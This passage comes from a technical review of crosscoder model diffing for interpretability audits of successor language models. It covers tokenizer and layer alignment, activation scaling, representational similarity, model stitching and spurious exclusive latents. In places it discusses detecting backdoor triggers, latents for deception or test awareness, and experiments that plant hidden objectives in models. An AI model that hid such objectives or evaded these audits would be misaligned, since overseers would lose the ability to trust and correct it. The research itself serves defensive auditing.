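Researchers who train one language model on the predictions of another face the same tokenizer problem and have found solutions that discard less. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) aligns both models' tokens to the same string of characters. If a token in one model overlaps several tokens in the other, the method divides its log-probability among them using weights that add up to 1, so it counts each log-probability exactly once. *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning* does something similar within words, which it separates at spaces.

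Other methods match the two vocabularies. *X-Token* (2026) describes several, including MinED, which pairs each token with the most similarly spelled token in the other vocabulary. *TokAlign++* (2026) learns a vector for each token, then matches the two sets of vectors with a technique for compiling bilingual dictionaries.

None of these solves the auditor's problem. The methods that divide up predictions work because log-probabilities can be added:

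$$\log p(\text{“1989”})=\log p(\text{“198”})+\log p(\text{“9”}\mid\text{“198”})$$

If model A reads "1989" as one token and model B splits it into "198" and "9", the sum or average of model B's two activations won't necessarily correspond to model A's single activation. Matching the vocabularies doesn't help much, because it pairs "bank" in one model with "bank" in the other regardless of context, while a crosscoder needs both models' activations for "bank" in the same sentence.

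For activations, Ognev and colleagues kept Jiralerspong and Bricken's text windows and improved the details. For example, they store the character position of every pair in the original text, so they can add another model later without changing the data for the earlier ones. This would be useful to an auditor who expects a series of successors. Where the new model's tokens don't fit the existing windows, they leave those positions out of its training.

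### Choosing the layers

After pairing the tokens, the auditor has to choose which layers to compare, usually the middle layer of each model. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared layer 12 of 24 in GPT-OSS-20B with layer 16 of 36 in the DeepSeek model, which is slightly before halfway.

The best support for matching layers by relative depth comes from Wolfram and Schein's *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025). They ran 2,048 web texts through 24 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. For each text, they found the ten others with the most similar activations at a given layer, then checked whether the same ten were the most similar at a layer in another model. This test needs no translation between the models because it compares distances only within each model.

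For a text about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of their ten neighbours. Layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma shared six, although layers 10 and 30 of Llama itself had none in common. In every pair of models, layers at similar relative depths resembled each other more than other layers did.

Relative depth is only a rough guide to matching layers. In the ice-climbing example, layer 10 is about a third of the way through Llama, while layer 20 is almost halfway through Gemma. Relative depth is even less reliable for models of very different sizes. When Wolfram and Schein compared an 80-layer Llama with a 32-layer Mistral model, the early layers corresponded almost one to one, but a long stretch of Llama's middle layers corresponded to only a few in Mistral. If a successor is much deeper than its predecessor, several of its middle layers may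 match the same old layer equally well.

The tokenizer can also affect which layers correspond between two models. *Alignment without Transfer* (2026) measured how closely the representation of a sentence matched that of its translation in models trained on English and German. The match first reached a score of 0.90 at layer 13 with a tokenizer designed for 419 languages, and at layer 10 with one designed for just the two. Changing only the tokenizer might therefore move some of a model's computation to different layers.

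An auditor can measure which layers correspond instead of matching them by relative depth. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) uses SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis) to find the layer in a larger model that is most similar to a chosen layer in a small one. SVCCA reduces each layer's activations to their main directions, then measures how strongly the two sets of directions correlate. The best match for layer 6 of 12 in GPT-2 small was layer 10 of 24 in GPT-2 medium, whereas matching by relative depth would have given layer 12.

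Chen and colleagues had an easier task than an auditor of unrelated models. The models in each pair they compared came from one family and shared a tokenizer, and they excluded special tokens and used no text in a chat template. The measure could also mislead an auditor because it selects the layers at which the models are most alike, and a dangerous difference may be easier to see at other layers.

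Wolfram and Schein compared Gemma-2-9B with its instruction-tuned version and found the two similar at every depth on web text. On prompts that contained instructions, the later layers were much less similar. This suggests that an auditor who matched layers using web pages and then compared only the middle ones could miss much of what post-training had changed.

### Comparing many layers at once

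For very different models, Lindsey and colleagues suggest training a crosscoder on several layers of both models. Each latent then has a decoder vector for each of those layers, and the lengths of these vectors show where each model uses the concept that the latent represents.

This would avoid a problem with comparing single layers. In an 18-layer model, Lindsey and colleagues found that most latents are strongest at one layer and weaken before and after it, often gradually. Suppose both models represent a concept equally well, but the auditor compares the layer where it peaks in model A with a layer some way from its peak in model B. The relative decoder norm might then be 0.8 instead of 0.5, and the concept would look much more characteristic of A than it is.

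Lindsey and colleagues trained such a crosscoder on ten evenly spaced layers in each of three models of increasing size, which gave every latent 30 decoder lengths. They then used non-negative matrix factorisation to describe each latent's 30 lengths as a mixture of four recurring patterns. One pattern covered the early layers of all three models, and another covered their later layers. A third covered the middle layers of the smallest model, and the fourth covered the middle layers of the two larger models.

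They take this as a sign that new kinds of representation appear in the middle layers as models grow. This would be awkward for an auditor, because crosscoders usually compare models at those layers. If a retrained successor is also much larger, its middle layers may contain many representations that have no match in the old model, mostly because the successor is more capable, and these are not necessarily dangerous.

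The evidence for this is thin. Lindsey and colleagues call the analysis very preliminary, and they did not examine the latents responsible for the split. Wolfram and Schein found that middle layers were about as similar across models as early and late ones. The two findings may be compatible, since a few strong features can determine which texts are neighbours, and two models could share those features but differ in thousands of weaker ones. In the ice-climbing example, for instance, many of the shared neighbours ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter.

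Using many layers also takes a lot of compute. According to Lindsey and colleagues, a crosscoder on 18 layers takes as much compute to train as 18 separate SAEs with dictionaries of the same size, so comparing ten layers per model would take about ten times as much compute as comparing one. They tried to save compute by limiting each latent to a few neighbouring layers, but this worked no better than training a smaller crosscoder on all the layers.

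Ognev and colleagues show that comparing models at a different depth can change the result even when everything else stays the same. They measured how much of the variation in one model's activations they could reconstruct from another model's latents. In an early version of their set-up, the average was 65% at half depth and 60% at about 85% depth. An auditor who reported how much two models have in common would have to state which layers were compared.

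### Scale and outliers

A crosscoder's loss adds up squared errors from both models. If model B's activations are ten times as long as model A's, the same relative error adds 100 times as much to the loss in B, and most of the dictionary will end up representing B. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore rescale the activations of both models to the same median length. For models with widths of 4,096 and 2,880, that length is √((4096 + 2880) / 2), or about 59. For the same reason, Lindsey and colleagues normalise each layer separately in a crosscoder that covers many layers.

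Median activation lengths differed by three orders of magnitude among the four models that Ognev and colleagues compared. Their method chooses which latents fire by adding up scores from all four models. With raw activations, Gemma 3 contributed 93% of the total, so its scores in effect determined which latents fired for the other models too. Rescaling the activations overcorrected, reducing Gemma's share to 7%. The shares became equal only when the researchers normalised the scores.

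A standard crosscoder also sums contributions from each model, so equal activation lengths may not give the two models equal influence over its latents. Ognev and colleagues trained one on the same four models for comparison. It explained 68% to 69% of the variance in three of them but only 23% in Gemma. They don't attribute this failure to scale, but an auditor should check the reconstruction of each model separately, because a good average can hide a poor result for one model.

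Jiralerspong and Bricken found that even within one model, Qwen, a few activations had norms up to ten times the median, especially at the first token of a text. Without a correction, each of these could contribute as much to the loss as 100 ordinary activations. They therefore excluded from the loss any activation whose norm was more than twice the median for its batch.

Excluding the first token probably does little harm, because the model has no earlier text to process at that point. But the rule excludes activations by length, not position, so it also removes any later activation that is unusually long. Such an activation might be a numerical quirk or a sign of a rare state that an auditor would want to know about. The auditor could easily check by listing the excluded tokens.

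### Models with expert routing

Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts architecture. In an ordinary "dense" transformer, every token passes through the same weights at each layer. A mixture-of-experts model instead has many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router network that sends each token to a few of them. This lets developers build a much larger model without a matching increase in computation per token.

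A crosscoder can compare a mixture-of-experts model with a dense one without any changes, because the experts add their results to the residual stream like any other part of a layer. Jiralerspong and Bricken's second comparison did this with GPT-OSS-20B, a mixture-of-experts model, and the dense DeepSeek model.

Routing could still make the diff harder to interpret. A small change in wording can send a token to different experts. If those experts represent the same concept in different directions, the crosscoder might need several latents for it, where one would be enough for a dense model. The auditor would then see extra latents that seem exclusive to the new model.

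It is not yet clear how often this happens. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) compares a small dense model with a small mixture-of-experts model and finds fewer latents specific to the mixture-of-experts model, the opposite of what this worry predicts. But the two models were trained independently from scratch, so the result mixes the effects of routing with those of separate training. Separating these effects would also require comparing two dense models trained independently on the same data.

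## How alike separately trained models are inside

Pairing tokens and layers lets an auditor train a crosscoder on two unrelated models, but it can find shared concepts only if the models have some. Two networks that started from different random weights could in principle predict text equally well using quite different concepts. Nearly every concept in the successor would then be new, and the auditor would have to start again.

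Researchers who call separately trained models alike may mean any of three things:

- The models arrange texts similarly, so passages that lie close together in one model's activations also lie close together in the other's.
- Their individual concepts match. If the old model has a direction for Taiwan's political status, the new one has a direction that does the same job.
- Their circuits match. A circuit is a chain of computation that produces a concept or acts on it, such as the steps from "this request is dangerous" to a refusal.

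Evidence that two models are alike in one way is not evidence that they are alike in another. They can represent the same passages as similar and still differ in many of their concepts, and they can share a concept that affects the behavior of only one of them.

### The platonic representation hypothesis

The best-known claim about likeness concerns the overall arrangement of models' representations. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different data, for different purposes and even on different media are converging on a single statistical model of reality. One reason it gives is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so more general models are more likely to have similar ones. Another is that a larger model is more likely to reach the best representation. Both effects would help an auditor,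 because a successor is usually more general than its predecessor and often larger.

Huh and colleagues mainly use a neighbour test like the one Wolfram and Schein used on language models. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more benchmark tasks were more alike in which images they represented as similar. Huh and colleagues also found, using Wikipedia images and their captions, that the better a language model predicts text, the more its neighbours match those of a vision model.

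Later critics questioned the measures. Besides neighbour tests, researchers often use centered kernel alignment (CKA). Let *X* and *Y* hold two models' activations on the same *n* texts, with one row per text and the average subtracted. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

where the double bars with subscript *F* mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two sets of activations are identical apart from rotation and overall scale, and ideally it would be 0 if they were unrelated.

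In practice, unrelated activations score above 0. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that this chance score grows with the width of the models relative to the number of texts, so wider models look more alike. Deeper models also look more alike if researchers compare every pair of layers and report the best score, because more pairs give more chances of a high score. Width affects neighbour tests much less. With ten neighbours and 1,024 texts, chance agreement is 10/1,023, or about 1%.

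Gröger and colleagues corrected for chance by shuffling which activations belonged to which inputs, recalculating the score many times, and counting only the similarity above what shuffling produced. Across 204 pairs of a language model and a vision model, this correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for the neighbour test stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are becoming more alike in which inputs are neighbours, but not in the distances between them.

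This conclusion is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting for the choice of the best layers can by itself remove the trend in CKA, so whether the overall geometry converges remains open. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that CKA and neighbour tests differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret.

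A control experiment may matter more to an auditor than the trend. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared language models from eight families on 800 reasoning problems. Pairs of untrained models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864, higher than the 0.612 for trained pairs. A high score can therefore come from the architecture and the input, even if the models have learned nothing in common. The models' activations have more dimensions than there were problems, so the width effect probably inflates both figures.

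### Stitching two models together

A more direct test is to carry activations from one model into another and see whether the second can use them. This is model stitching, which Lenc and Vedaldi used on image classifiers in 2015. Chen and colleagues applied it to pairs of language models, each with a smaller model A and a larger model B. They learned two stitching maps, one up from A to B and one down from B to A:

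$$T_\uparrow(a^A)=P_\uparrow a^A+b_\uparrow,\qquad T_\downarrow(a^B)=P_\downarrow a^B+b_\downarrow$$

Each map multiplies the activation by a learned matrix *P* and adds a learned constant *b*. Training minimises

$$\|T_\uparrow(a^A)-a^B\|^2+\|T_\downarrow(a^B)-a^A\|^2+\alpha\left(\|T_\downarrow(T_\uparrow(a^A))-a^A\|^2+\|T_\uparrow(T_\downarrow(a^B))-a^B\|^2\right)$$

The first two terms penalise translations that differ from the other model's real activation, and the bracketed terms penalise round trips that don't recover the original activation.

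Chen and colleagues tested the maps by running one model's early layers, translating the output, and feeding it into the other model's later layers. They measured this stitched model's next-token loss, which is lower when the model gives the correct next token a higher probability. The percentages compare each stitched model with the unmodified model that supplies the later layers.

| Pair (A and B) | A alone | B alone | A into B | B into A |
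|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 (+27%) | 4.21 (+17%) |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 (+11%) | 3.35 (+9.1%) |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 (+39%) | 2.73 (+8.3%) |

The 39% for Gemma is the increase in loss from 2.36 for the 9B model alone to 3.28 for the stitched model. On a geometric average, the stitched model gives the correct token about 40% as much probability as the 9B model does.

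Chen and colleagues attribute the losses to the weaker model in each pair, which they say limits the stitched model. That fits GPT-2, where the stitched model's loss of 3.08 is almost the same as the small model's. It doesn't fully explain Gemma, where the stitched model does much worse than the 2B model alone. Some of what the 2B model represents must be lost in the mapping between the models or reach the 9B model's later layers in a form they can't use.

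The 2B model's smaller width is not the main cause. When Chen and colleagues mapped the 9B model's activations into the 2B model's space and back, the loss rose only 13%, to 2.66.

### Moving an old dictionary into a new model

If an affine map connects two models, an auditor can also move a whole SAE from one to the other. The auditor translates the new model's activation down, applies the old SAE, and translates the reconstruction back up. Because the maps are affine, these steps amount to one new SAE, whose parameters follow directly from the old ones:

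$$w_i'=P_\downarrow^{\top}w_i,\qquad b_i'=b_i+w_i\cdot b_\downarrow,\qquad d_i'=P_\uparrow d_i,\qquad c'=P_\uparrow c+b_\uparrow$$

Each latent keeps its place in the dictionary, and so its old label.

The transferred SAEs worked, but much worse than the originals. For Gemma, the share of variance left unexplained rose from 0.21 in the 2B model to 0.42 in the 9B model. It rose from 0.11 to 0.39 for GPT-2 and from 0.17 to 0.52 for Pythia.

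Part of the reason is a limit on rank. Activations have 2,304 dimensions in Gemma 2 2B and 3,584 in the 9B model. The transferred SAE's inputs and outputs all pass through the smaller space, so it can cover at most 2,304 independent directions in the larger model and misses the other 1,280. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions mostly for increasingly specific concepts. If so, an SAE transferred from the old model would miss much of what is new in a wider successor.

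A transferred SAE is more useful as a starting point for training. In the Pythia pair, it reached around 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% less computation than an SAE trained from random weights. This includes the computation for the stitching map, about 1% of what training an SAE takes, but assumes that the old SAE already exists. Starting from a transferred SAE may not save an auditor time, because further training changes the latents' directions, although less than training from scratch does, and somebody has to check that the old labels still fit.

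Chen and colleagues also transferred single directions. To make a model answer in German, for example, they subtracted its average activation on English text from its average activation on German text and steered the model with the difference. They mapped such vectors from the 2B model to the 9B model and compared them with vectors computed directly in the 9B model. The table gives the share of answers in the target language, over 163 prompts that did not request that language.

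| Language | Vector from the 9B model | Vector translated from the 2B model |
|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |
| French | 9% | 69% |

Transfer tended to work better for languages that are common in web text. That is discouraging for an audit, because many of the concepts an auditor cares about most, such as a backdoor's trigger, are rare. For French, the 9B model's own vector barely worked but the translated one worked, so a failure to steer doesn't always mean that the model lacks the concept or that the translation was bad.

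Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well than those for languages. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because they computed the formatting vectors at the end of a chat prompt, while the maps were trained on data without chat-template tokens.

All of these pairs are an easier case than two generations of a frontier model. The two models in each pair share a family, a tokenizer and training data, and the largest model has only 9 billion parameters. A successor is normally trained on newer data, often with a new tokenizer and different post-training. The losses after stitching therefore probably understate the problem.

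### Matching concepts one at a time

An auditor can't tell from an average loss which concepts have counterparts in the other model. Two studies from 2024 looked for counterparts by training SAEs on each model separately and pairing latents that fire on the same tokens.

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with a Mamba model of similar size, which carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. Both models had the same tokenizer and training data. For each latent in Pythia, the researchers searched every layer of Mamba for the latent whose firing correlated best with it over a million tokens.

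The best matches had an average correlation of 0.74, compared with 0.76 between two Pythia models trained from different random weights, so changing the architecture lowered the correlation very little. Two sets of SAEs trained on the same Pythia model reached only 0.81, so most of the shortfall from 1 came from the SAEs, not the language models. Luck can't explain the result. Taking the best of more than half a million candidates will produce some high correlations by chance, but the same search among individual neurons found almost no similarity.

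Latents with near-perfect matches were mostly simple ones that fire on a particular word, prefix or punctuation mark. More complex latents typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, often because the two latents in a pair fired on the same theme but with different strengths on different examples. The latents that matter to an auditor, such as those for deception or awareness of being tested, would presumably be among the complex ones.

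*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) includes a comparison of Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B, a pair that resembles a predecessor and its successor. After pairing the two models' latents by correlation, the researchers used SVCCA to measure how similarly the paired decoder vectors were arranged. For a group of 35 latents about emotions, the score was 0.60, compared with 0.12 for random pairings. For 21 latents about countries, it was 0.39 compared with 0.17, a difference that was not statistically significant.

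These scores describe only part of each dictionary. Lan and colleagues first discarded pairs that fired mainly on spaces or punctuation, pairs with no top token in common, and cases in which several latents had the same partner, which typically left about 20% of the pairs. Some of the discarded latents may have had good counterparts, but an auditor couldn't leave out 80% of the pairs.

### One dictionary for several models

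Training a separate sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each model and then matching their features mixes differences between the SAEs with differences between the models. Newer methods avoid this by training a single dictionary of features for several models, as a crosscoder does, but they are designed to find what the models share, not how they differ.

Ognev and colleagues trained such a dictionary on their four models, each with about a billion parameters. Half of the time during training, the active latents were selected using only one randomly chosen model. Each model's latents also had to reconstruct the other models' activations. The dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as a separate SAE for each model. When latents were selected using each model alone, the median correlation of a latent's firing across models was 0.785, 1.8 times as high as for separate SAEs matched after training.

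Labels carried over fairly well too. Ognev and colleagues scored how clearly each label separates the text on which a latent fires from other text. About 17% of the labels scored at least 0.9 in one of the models, and these averaged 0.85 across all four. The low number of clear labels limits how much of a labelled dictionary an auditor could reuse. Sharing is not the main reason for the low number, since ordinary SAEs did no better under the same procedure.

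They also tested something close to an auditor's situation by freezing the dictionary and training only an encoder and decoder for a new model. Qwen3.5-2B, which has a partly different architecture, reached 97% of the explained variance of its own SAE, and Tencent's Hunyuan-1.8B reached 101%. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reports a similar result for a method that first translates every model's activations into a common space. An SAE trained in that space on four models left 13% to 15% of the variance unexplained for those models and 11% for OLMo, which it was not trained on. These percentages don't include anything lost in translating the activations.

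A new model can have new concepts even if a frozen dictionary reconstructs its activations well. The dictionary has no latent for a concept that none of the earlier models had, so the concept has to show up as a mixture of old latents or in the reconstruction error. If the concept is rare, the average error will hardly change.

In a harder test, *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) measured how well other models' concepts predict a new model's activations. Wu and Che trained a dictionary on four models, computed the latents from those models alone, and gave the new model only a decoder. The dictionary left 59% of the variance unexplained when the new model was Mistral and 73% when it was Qwen, compared with 35% and 53% when those models were part of the training panel. Replacing the new model's activations with the prediction raised next-token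 loss by 0.27 for Mistral and 1.04 for Qwen.

Wu and Che trained a second dictionary on the unexplained part and found latents in Qwen for emergency powers, media suspension during unrest, and law-and-order arguments. Suppressing this group of latents reduced the share of answers that framed social issues in law-and-order terms from 100% to 42%, without affecting unrelated tasks.

They also planted hidden objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand, and a latent for the planted objective ranked first every time in the second dictionary. On Mistral, the best rank for such a latent was 12th with an ordinary SAE and 9th with a crosscoder. But they trained the second dictionary on answers in which the model was already pursuing the objective, so they knew which behavior to look for. The method also treats anything that all the reference models share as normal, even a flaw.

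### Whether the circuits match

The evidence is weakest for circuits. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers up to 50 times with the same data and architecture but different random seeds. They compared attention heads, the components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. They matched each head with the one in the same layer of another run whose attention pattern was most similar.

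In one eight-layer model, the average similarity of these best matches fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. In the deeper models, the least stable heads were around the middle layers, where auditors usually compare activations. The residual stream was more stable than the heads, so retrained models seem to produce similar activations with different heads. But Bali and colleagues measured the residual stream's similarity with CKA, which can make models look more alike than they are, and their largest model had only 124 million parameters.

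Some circuits do recur across separately trained models. Wang and colleagues found that Mamba has an induction circuit much like a transformer's, which continues a repeated pattern by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came next. This helps predict almost any text, so every language model is likely to learn it. The circuit that controls when a model refuses depends much more on the developer's choices in post-training.

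Other circuits match only in part. *What, Where, and How* (2026) compares two models that write code and finds that the same concepts have circuits in both. However, the models process these concepts in different layers, and the circuits build up differently from layer to layer. With only two models, the experiment can't show which difference in their training caused these differences.

Usama and Chang found a similar split between representing a problem and answering it. They identified the first layer where a simple classifier could predict from a model's activations whether its answer would be right. Average CKA between models was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. When a classifier trained on one model was used to predict whether another model would answer correctly, it was right 66% of the time, only about three percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome.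 Removing the directions the classifier used changed between 1.5% and 5.5% of answers. So even where two models share some information about whether an answer is right, they may hardly use it.

Studies of single latents lead to the same conclusion. Ognev and colleagues scored how closely each shared latent is tied to particular inputs and to particular outputs. Between models, the input scores had an average correlation of 0.52 and the output scores 0.48, far below the agreement on labels. Chen and colleagues followed one latent in GPT-2 small that switches an attention head off. After they transferred it to GPT-2 medium, it still switched a head off but also switched another on. An auditor who checked only for the original effect would have missed the new one.

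### How much likeness an audit needs

A crosscoder needs enough of the two models' concepts to be active on the same text, but the models don't need to have the same overall geometry. The evidence that separately trained models meet this requirement is good for simple concepts and mixed for complex ones. To reuse a label from an earlier audit, the matched latent must also fire on the right text in the new model, including rare cases. An auditor can test this by running the new model on the examples that originally supported the label.

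Reusing a safety verdict also requires the concept to have the same effects in both models, and correlations of about 0.5 are too low to assume this. The auditor would have to steer or suppress the concept in the new model and compare the results with those from the old one.

High average similarity can't replace these tests, because an audit has to hold for each concept its verdict depends on. A vector that works for German doesn't help if the verdict depends on a concept that behaves like Greek. The list of concepts to test might be much shorter than the dictionary if the earlier auditors recorded which ones their verdict depended on.

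## Why a latent can look exclusive to one model when it is not

An auditor who diffs two models starts from the list of exclusive latents. Some of these latents are spurious, meaning that the crosscoder uses them to reconstruct only one model even though both models represent the concept. Spurious latents waste the auditor's time at best, and they can also mislead. For example, an auditor who sees a latent for dangerous requests listed as exclusive to the old model might wrongly conclude that the new model no longer recognises such requests.

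### Competition for places in the dictionary

A crosscoder has a limited number of latents, and training favors shared ones because each reduces the reconstruction error for both models. Suppose that, for each model that uses it, a latent reduces the error by 1.0 and adds a penalty of 0.4. It improves the loss by 1.2 if both models use it and by 0.6 if only one does. The crosscoder therefore assigns latents to shared concepts first, and its exclusive latents tend to fire often and combine several concepts.

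In work they describe as preliminary, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial activations built from concepts they had chosen. With 450 concepts (300 shared and 75 exclusive to each model) and a dictionary of 4,096 latents, exclusive and shared latents fired about equally often. When they raised the number of concepts to 700 (500 shared and 100 exclusive to each model) and cut the dictionary to 1,024 latents, the exclusive latents fired more often. The smaller dictionary still had more latents than there were concepts, so the effect can appear even when there are enough latents for every concept to have its own.

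Jiralerspong and Bricken saw another sign of this competition in a toy model with 2,048 concepts. Every type of crosscoder they tried learned the exclusive concepts later in training than the shared ones.

Competition mostly hides real differences, because some exclusive concepts never get a latent. But it also makes the exclusive latents that do form harder to trust. If one latent fires on both tool calls and legal boilerplate, an auditor can't tell which concept is specific to the model, or whether both are.

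Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reduced the competition with their permanently shared latents, known as designated shared latents. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) uses the same method to compare base models with their aligned versions, forcing 6% of the latents to be shared.

Minder and colleagues tried a more direct remedy by selecting the active latents separately for each model, so that shared latents lost their double advantage. More latents then looked exclusive to the chat model, but the number that really were exclusive did not increase. The bias towards shared latents therefore has a benefit, since it also prevents false alarms.

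### When the penalty removes a decoder vector

Minder and colleagues identified two faults in the original crosscoder loss, usually called the L1 loss. One, which they call complete shrinkage, affects concepts that both models represent but one represents more weakly.

Suppose a concept has strength *s* in a model's activation, and the latent contributes an amount *v* towards reconstructing it. The error that remains is (*s* − *v*)², and the penalty is λ*v*. The best contribution is

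$$v=\max\left(0,\;s-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)$$

Suppose λ is 2, and the concept has strength 3 in the chat model and 0.9 in the base model. The best contribution is then 2 for the chat model and zero for the base model. Reconstructing the base model's 0.9 would remove an error of 0.81 but add 1.8 to the penalty, and any smaller contribution would also add more to the penalty than it removed from the error. Training therefore shrinks the base decoder vector to zero, and the latent looks exclusive to the chat model. Yet the base model represents the concept at 30% of the chat model's strength, which the crosscoder leaves in the reconstruction error.

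Rescaling both models' activations to the same length prevents this from happening to all of one model's concepts at once, but it can still happen to an individual concept that is weaker in one model.

### One concept split between two latents

The other fault is latent decoupling. Suppose both models represent sarcasm equally strongly. The crosscoder can learn one shared latent with a decoder vector of length 1 in each model. It can also learn two latents that fire on the same text, one with lengths 1 and 0 and the other with lengths 0 and 1. The reconstructions are identical. If the latents fire with strength 3, so are the penalties:

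$$3\,(1+1)\,\lambda=3\,(1+0)\,\lambda+3\,(0+1)\,\lambda=6\lambda$$

The L1 loss does not favor the shared latent. If training instead produces a separate sarcasm latent for each model, sarcasm appears on both lists of exclusive latents.

A latent can also look exclusive when both models use a concept, but on texts that only partly overlap. Ideally, the crosscoder would then learn three latents: a shared one for the overlap and one for each model's other uses. But it can reach the same loss with two latents, each covering all of one model's uses. Each latent then looks exclusive to one model wherever it fires, even though both models use the concept on the overlapping text.

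In their L1 crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs, each with one chat-only and one base-only latent, whose directions were almost the same (cosine similarity above 0.9). In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents fired mainly on different text. In those cases the diff has found a real difference, but it makes an old concept look new when only the concept's use has changed.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues obtained a similar result with artificial data. They drew both models' concepts from a common pool and varied how often each concept was active in both models at once. Concepts that were rarely active in both at once appeared as exclusive latents, in equal numbers for each model, as in Anthropic's diffs of real models. This decoupling may also explain why some safety concepts appear twice in Jiralerspong and Bricken's diff of Llama and Qwen.

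### Measuring whether the concept is really absent

Minder and colleagues developed a test for both faults, which they call latent scaling. Take a latent *i* that looks exclusive to model A. The test finds the multiple β of the latent's contribution that best fits model B's real activations over many tokens *x*:

$$\beta_i^B=\underset{\beta}{\arg\min}\sum_x\left\|\beta f_i(x)\,d_i^A-a^B(x)\right\|^2=\frac{\sum_x f_i(x)\;d_i^A\cdot a^B(x)}{\|d_i^A\|^2\,\sum_x f_i(x)^2}$$

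The same calculation on model A's activations gives the value for A, and the result of the test is the ratio

$$\nu_i=\frac{\beta_i^B}{\beta_i^A}$$

A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to A, while a ratio near 1 means the concept is equally present in both models.

In the shrinkage example, A is the chat model and B is the base model. Suppose the latent fires with strength 2 on ten tokens, and its chat decoder vector has length 1. The chat activations have a component of 3 along that direction, so the value for A is (10 × 2 × 3) / (10 × 2²) = 1.5. The base activations have a component of 0.9, so the value for B is 0.45. The ratio of B to A is 0.3, even though the base decoder vector has length zero.

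Different situations can produce the same ratio. If the base model represented the concept at full strength on three of the ten tokens and not at all on the others, the ratio would be (3 × 2 × 3) / (10 × 2²), which is also 0.45. An auditor would have to check individual tokens to learn whether the old model had a weak version of the concept or used the same concept less often.

To tell the two faults apart, Minder and colleagues repeat the calculation separately on the crosscoder's reconstruction and on its error, the part of the activations it failed to reconstruct. If the concept turns up in the base model's error, the cause is shrinkage. If it turns up in the base model's reconstruction, other latents are supplying it, which points to decoupling. They count a latent as truly specific to the chat model if the ratio is below 0.2 for the error and below 0.5 for the reconstruction.

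### How many exclusive latents were spurious

The L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B and its chat version had 3,176 latents that looked exclusive to the chat model. Minder and colleagues judged that 2,132 of them (67%) were not exclusive. The BatchTopK crosscoder had only 134 latents that looked exclusive to the chat model, and one of them was not.

The shorter list doesn't fully explain the lower error rate. Minder and colleagues also compared the 3,176 L1 latents with the 3,176 BatchTopK latents that had the highest relative decoder norms, and BatchTopK had more chat-specific latents at any threshold. When they required both ratios to be below 0.2, they counted 301 for BatchTopK and 13 for L1. At 0.4, the counts were 979 and 201.

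BatchTopK avoids shrinkage because it does not directly penalize the length of a decoder vector. It discourages decoupling because it limits how many latents can be active, and using two latents for a concept instead of one shared latent counts twice toward that limit.

The advantage held for other models:

| Fine-tuned model | Apparently exclusive, L1 | Of these, false | Apparently exclusive, BatchTopK | Of these, false |
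|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none |

Each of the last two rows compares an already fine-tuned model with a version of it trained further on a narrow field. For these pairs, BatchTopK had no false positives, but only because it flagged no latents as exclusive to one model. An auditor couldn't conclude from this that nothing had changed. In the medical model, latent scaling identified 13 BatchTopK latents with both ratios below 0.2, which the relative decoder norm alone would have missed.

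A latent that passes these tests may still not represent a new concept. Barez and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can rotate the direction of an existing concept, and that dictionary methods can't yet distinguish a rotated concept from a new one. They recommend treating every exclusive latent as a hypothesis.

Latent scaling in its original form fails for a successor retrained from scratch. The formula multiplies a direction from model A by an activation from model B, which makes sense only if the two models share coordinates. If they don't, the product is close to noise, the ratio comes out near 0, and nearly every spurious latent is mistaken for a genuine one. If the activations have different widths, the auditor can't calculate the product.

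The auditor could first translate the latent's direction with a stitching map. Jiralerspong and Bricken do something similar. They steer one model with the original direction and the other with the translated one, then have a language model judge how similar the effects are. Similar effects are good evidence that the latent is not exclusive to one model. Different effects are weaker evidence that it is exclusive, because the translation may have failed, as it did for Chen and colleagues' Greek steering vector.

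### Different seeds give different dictionaries

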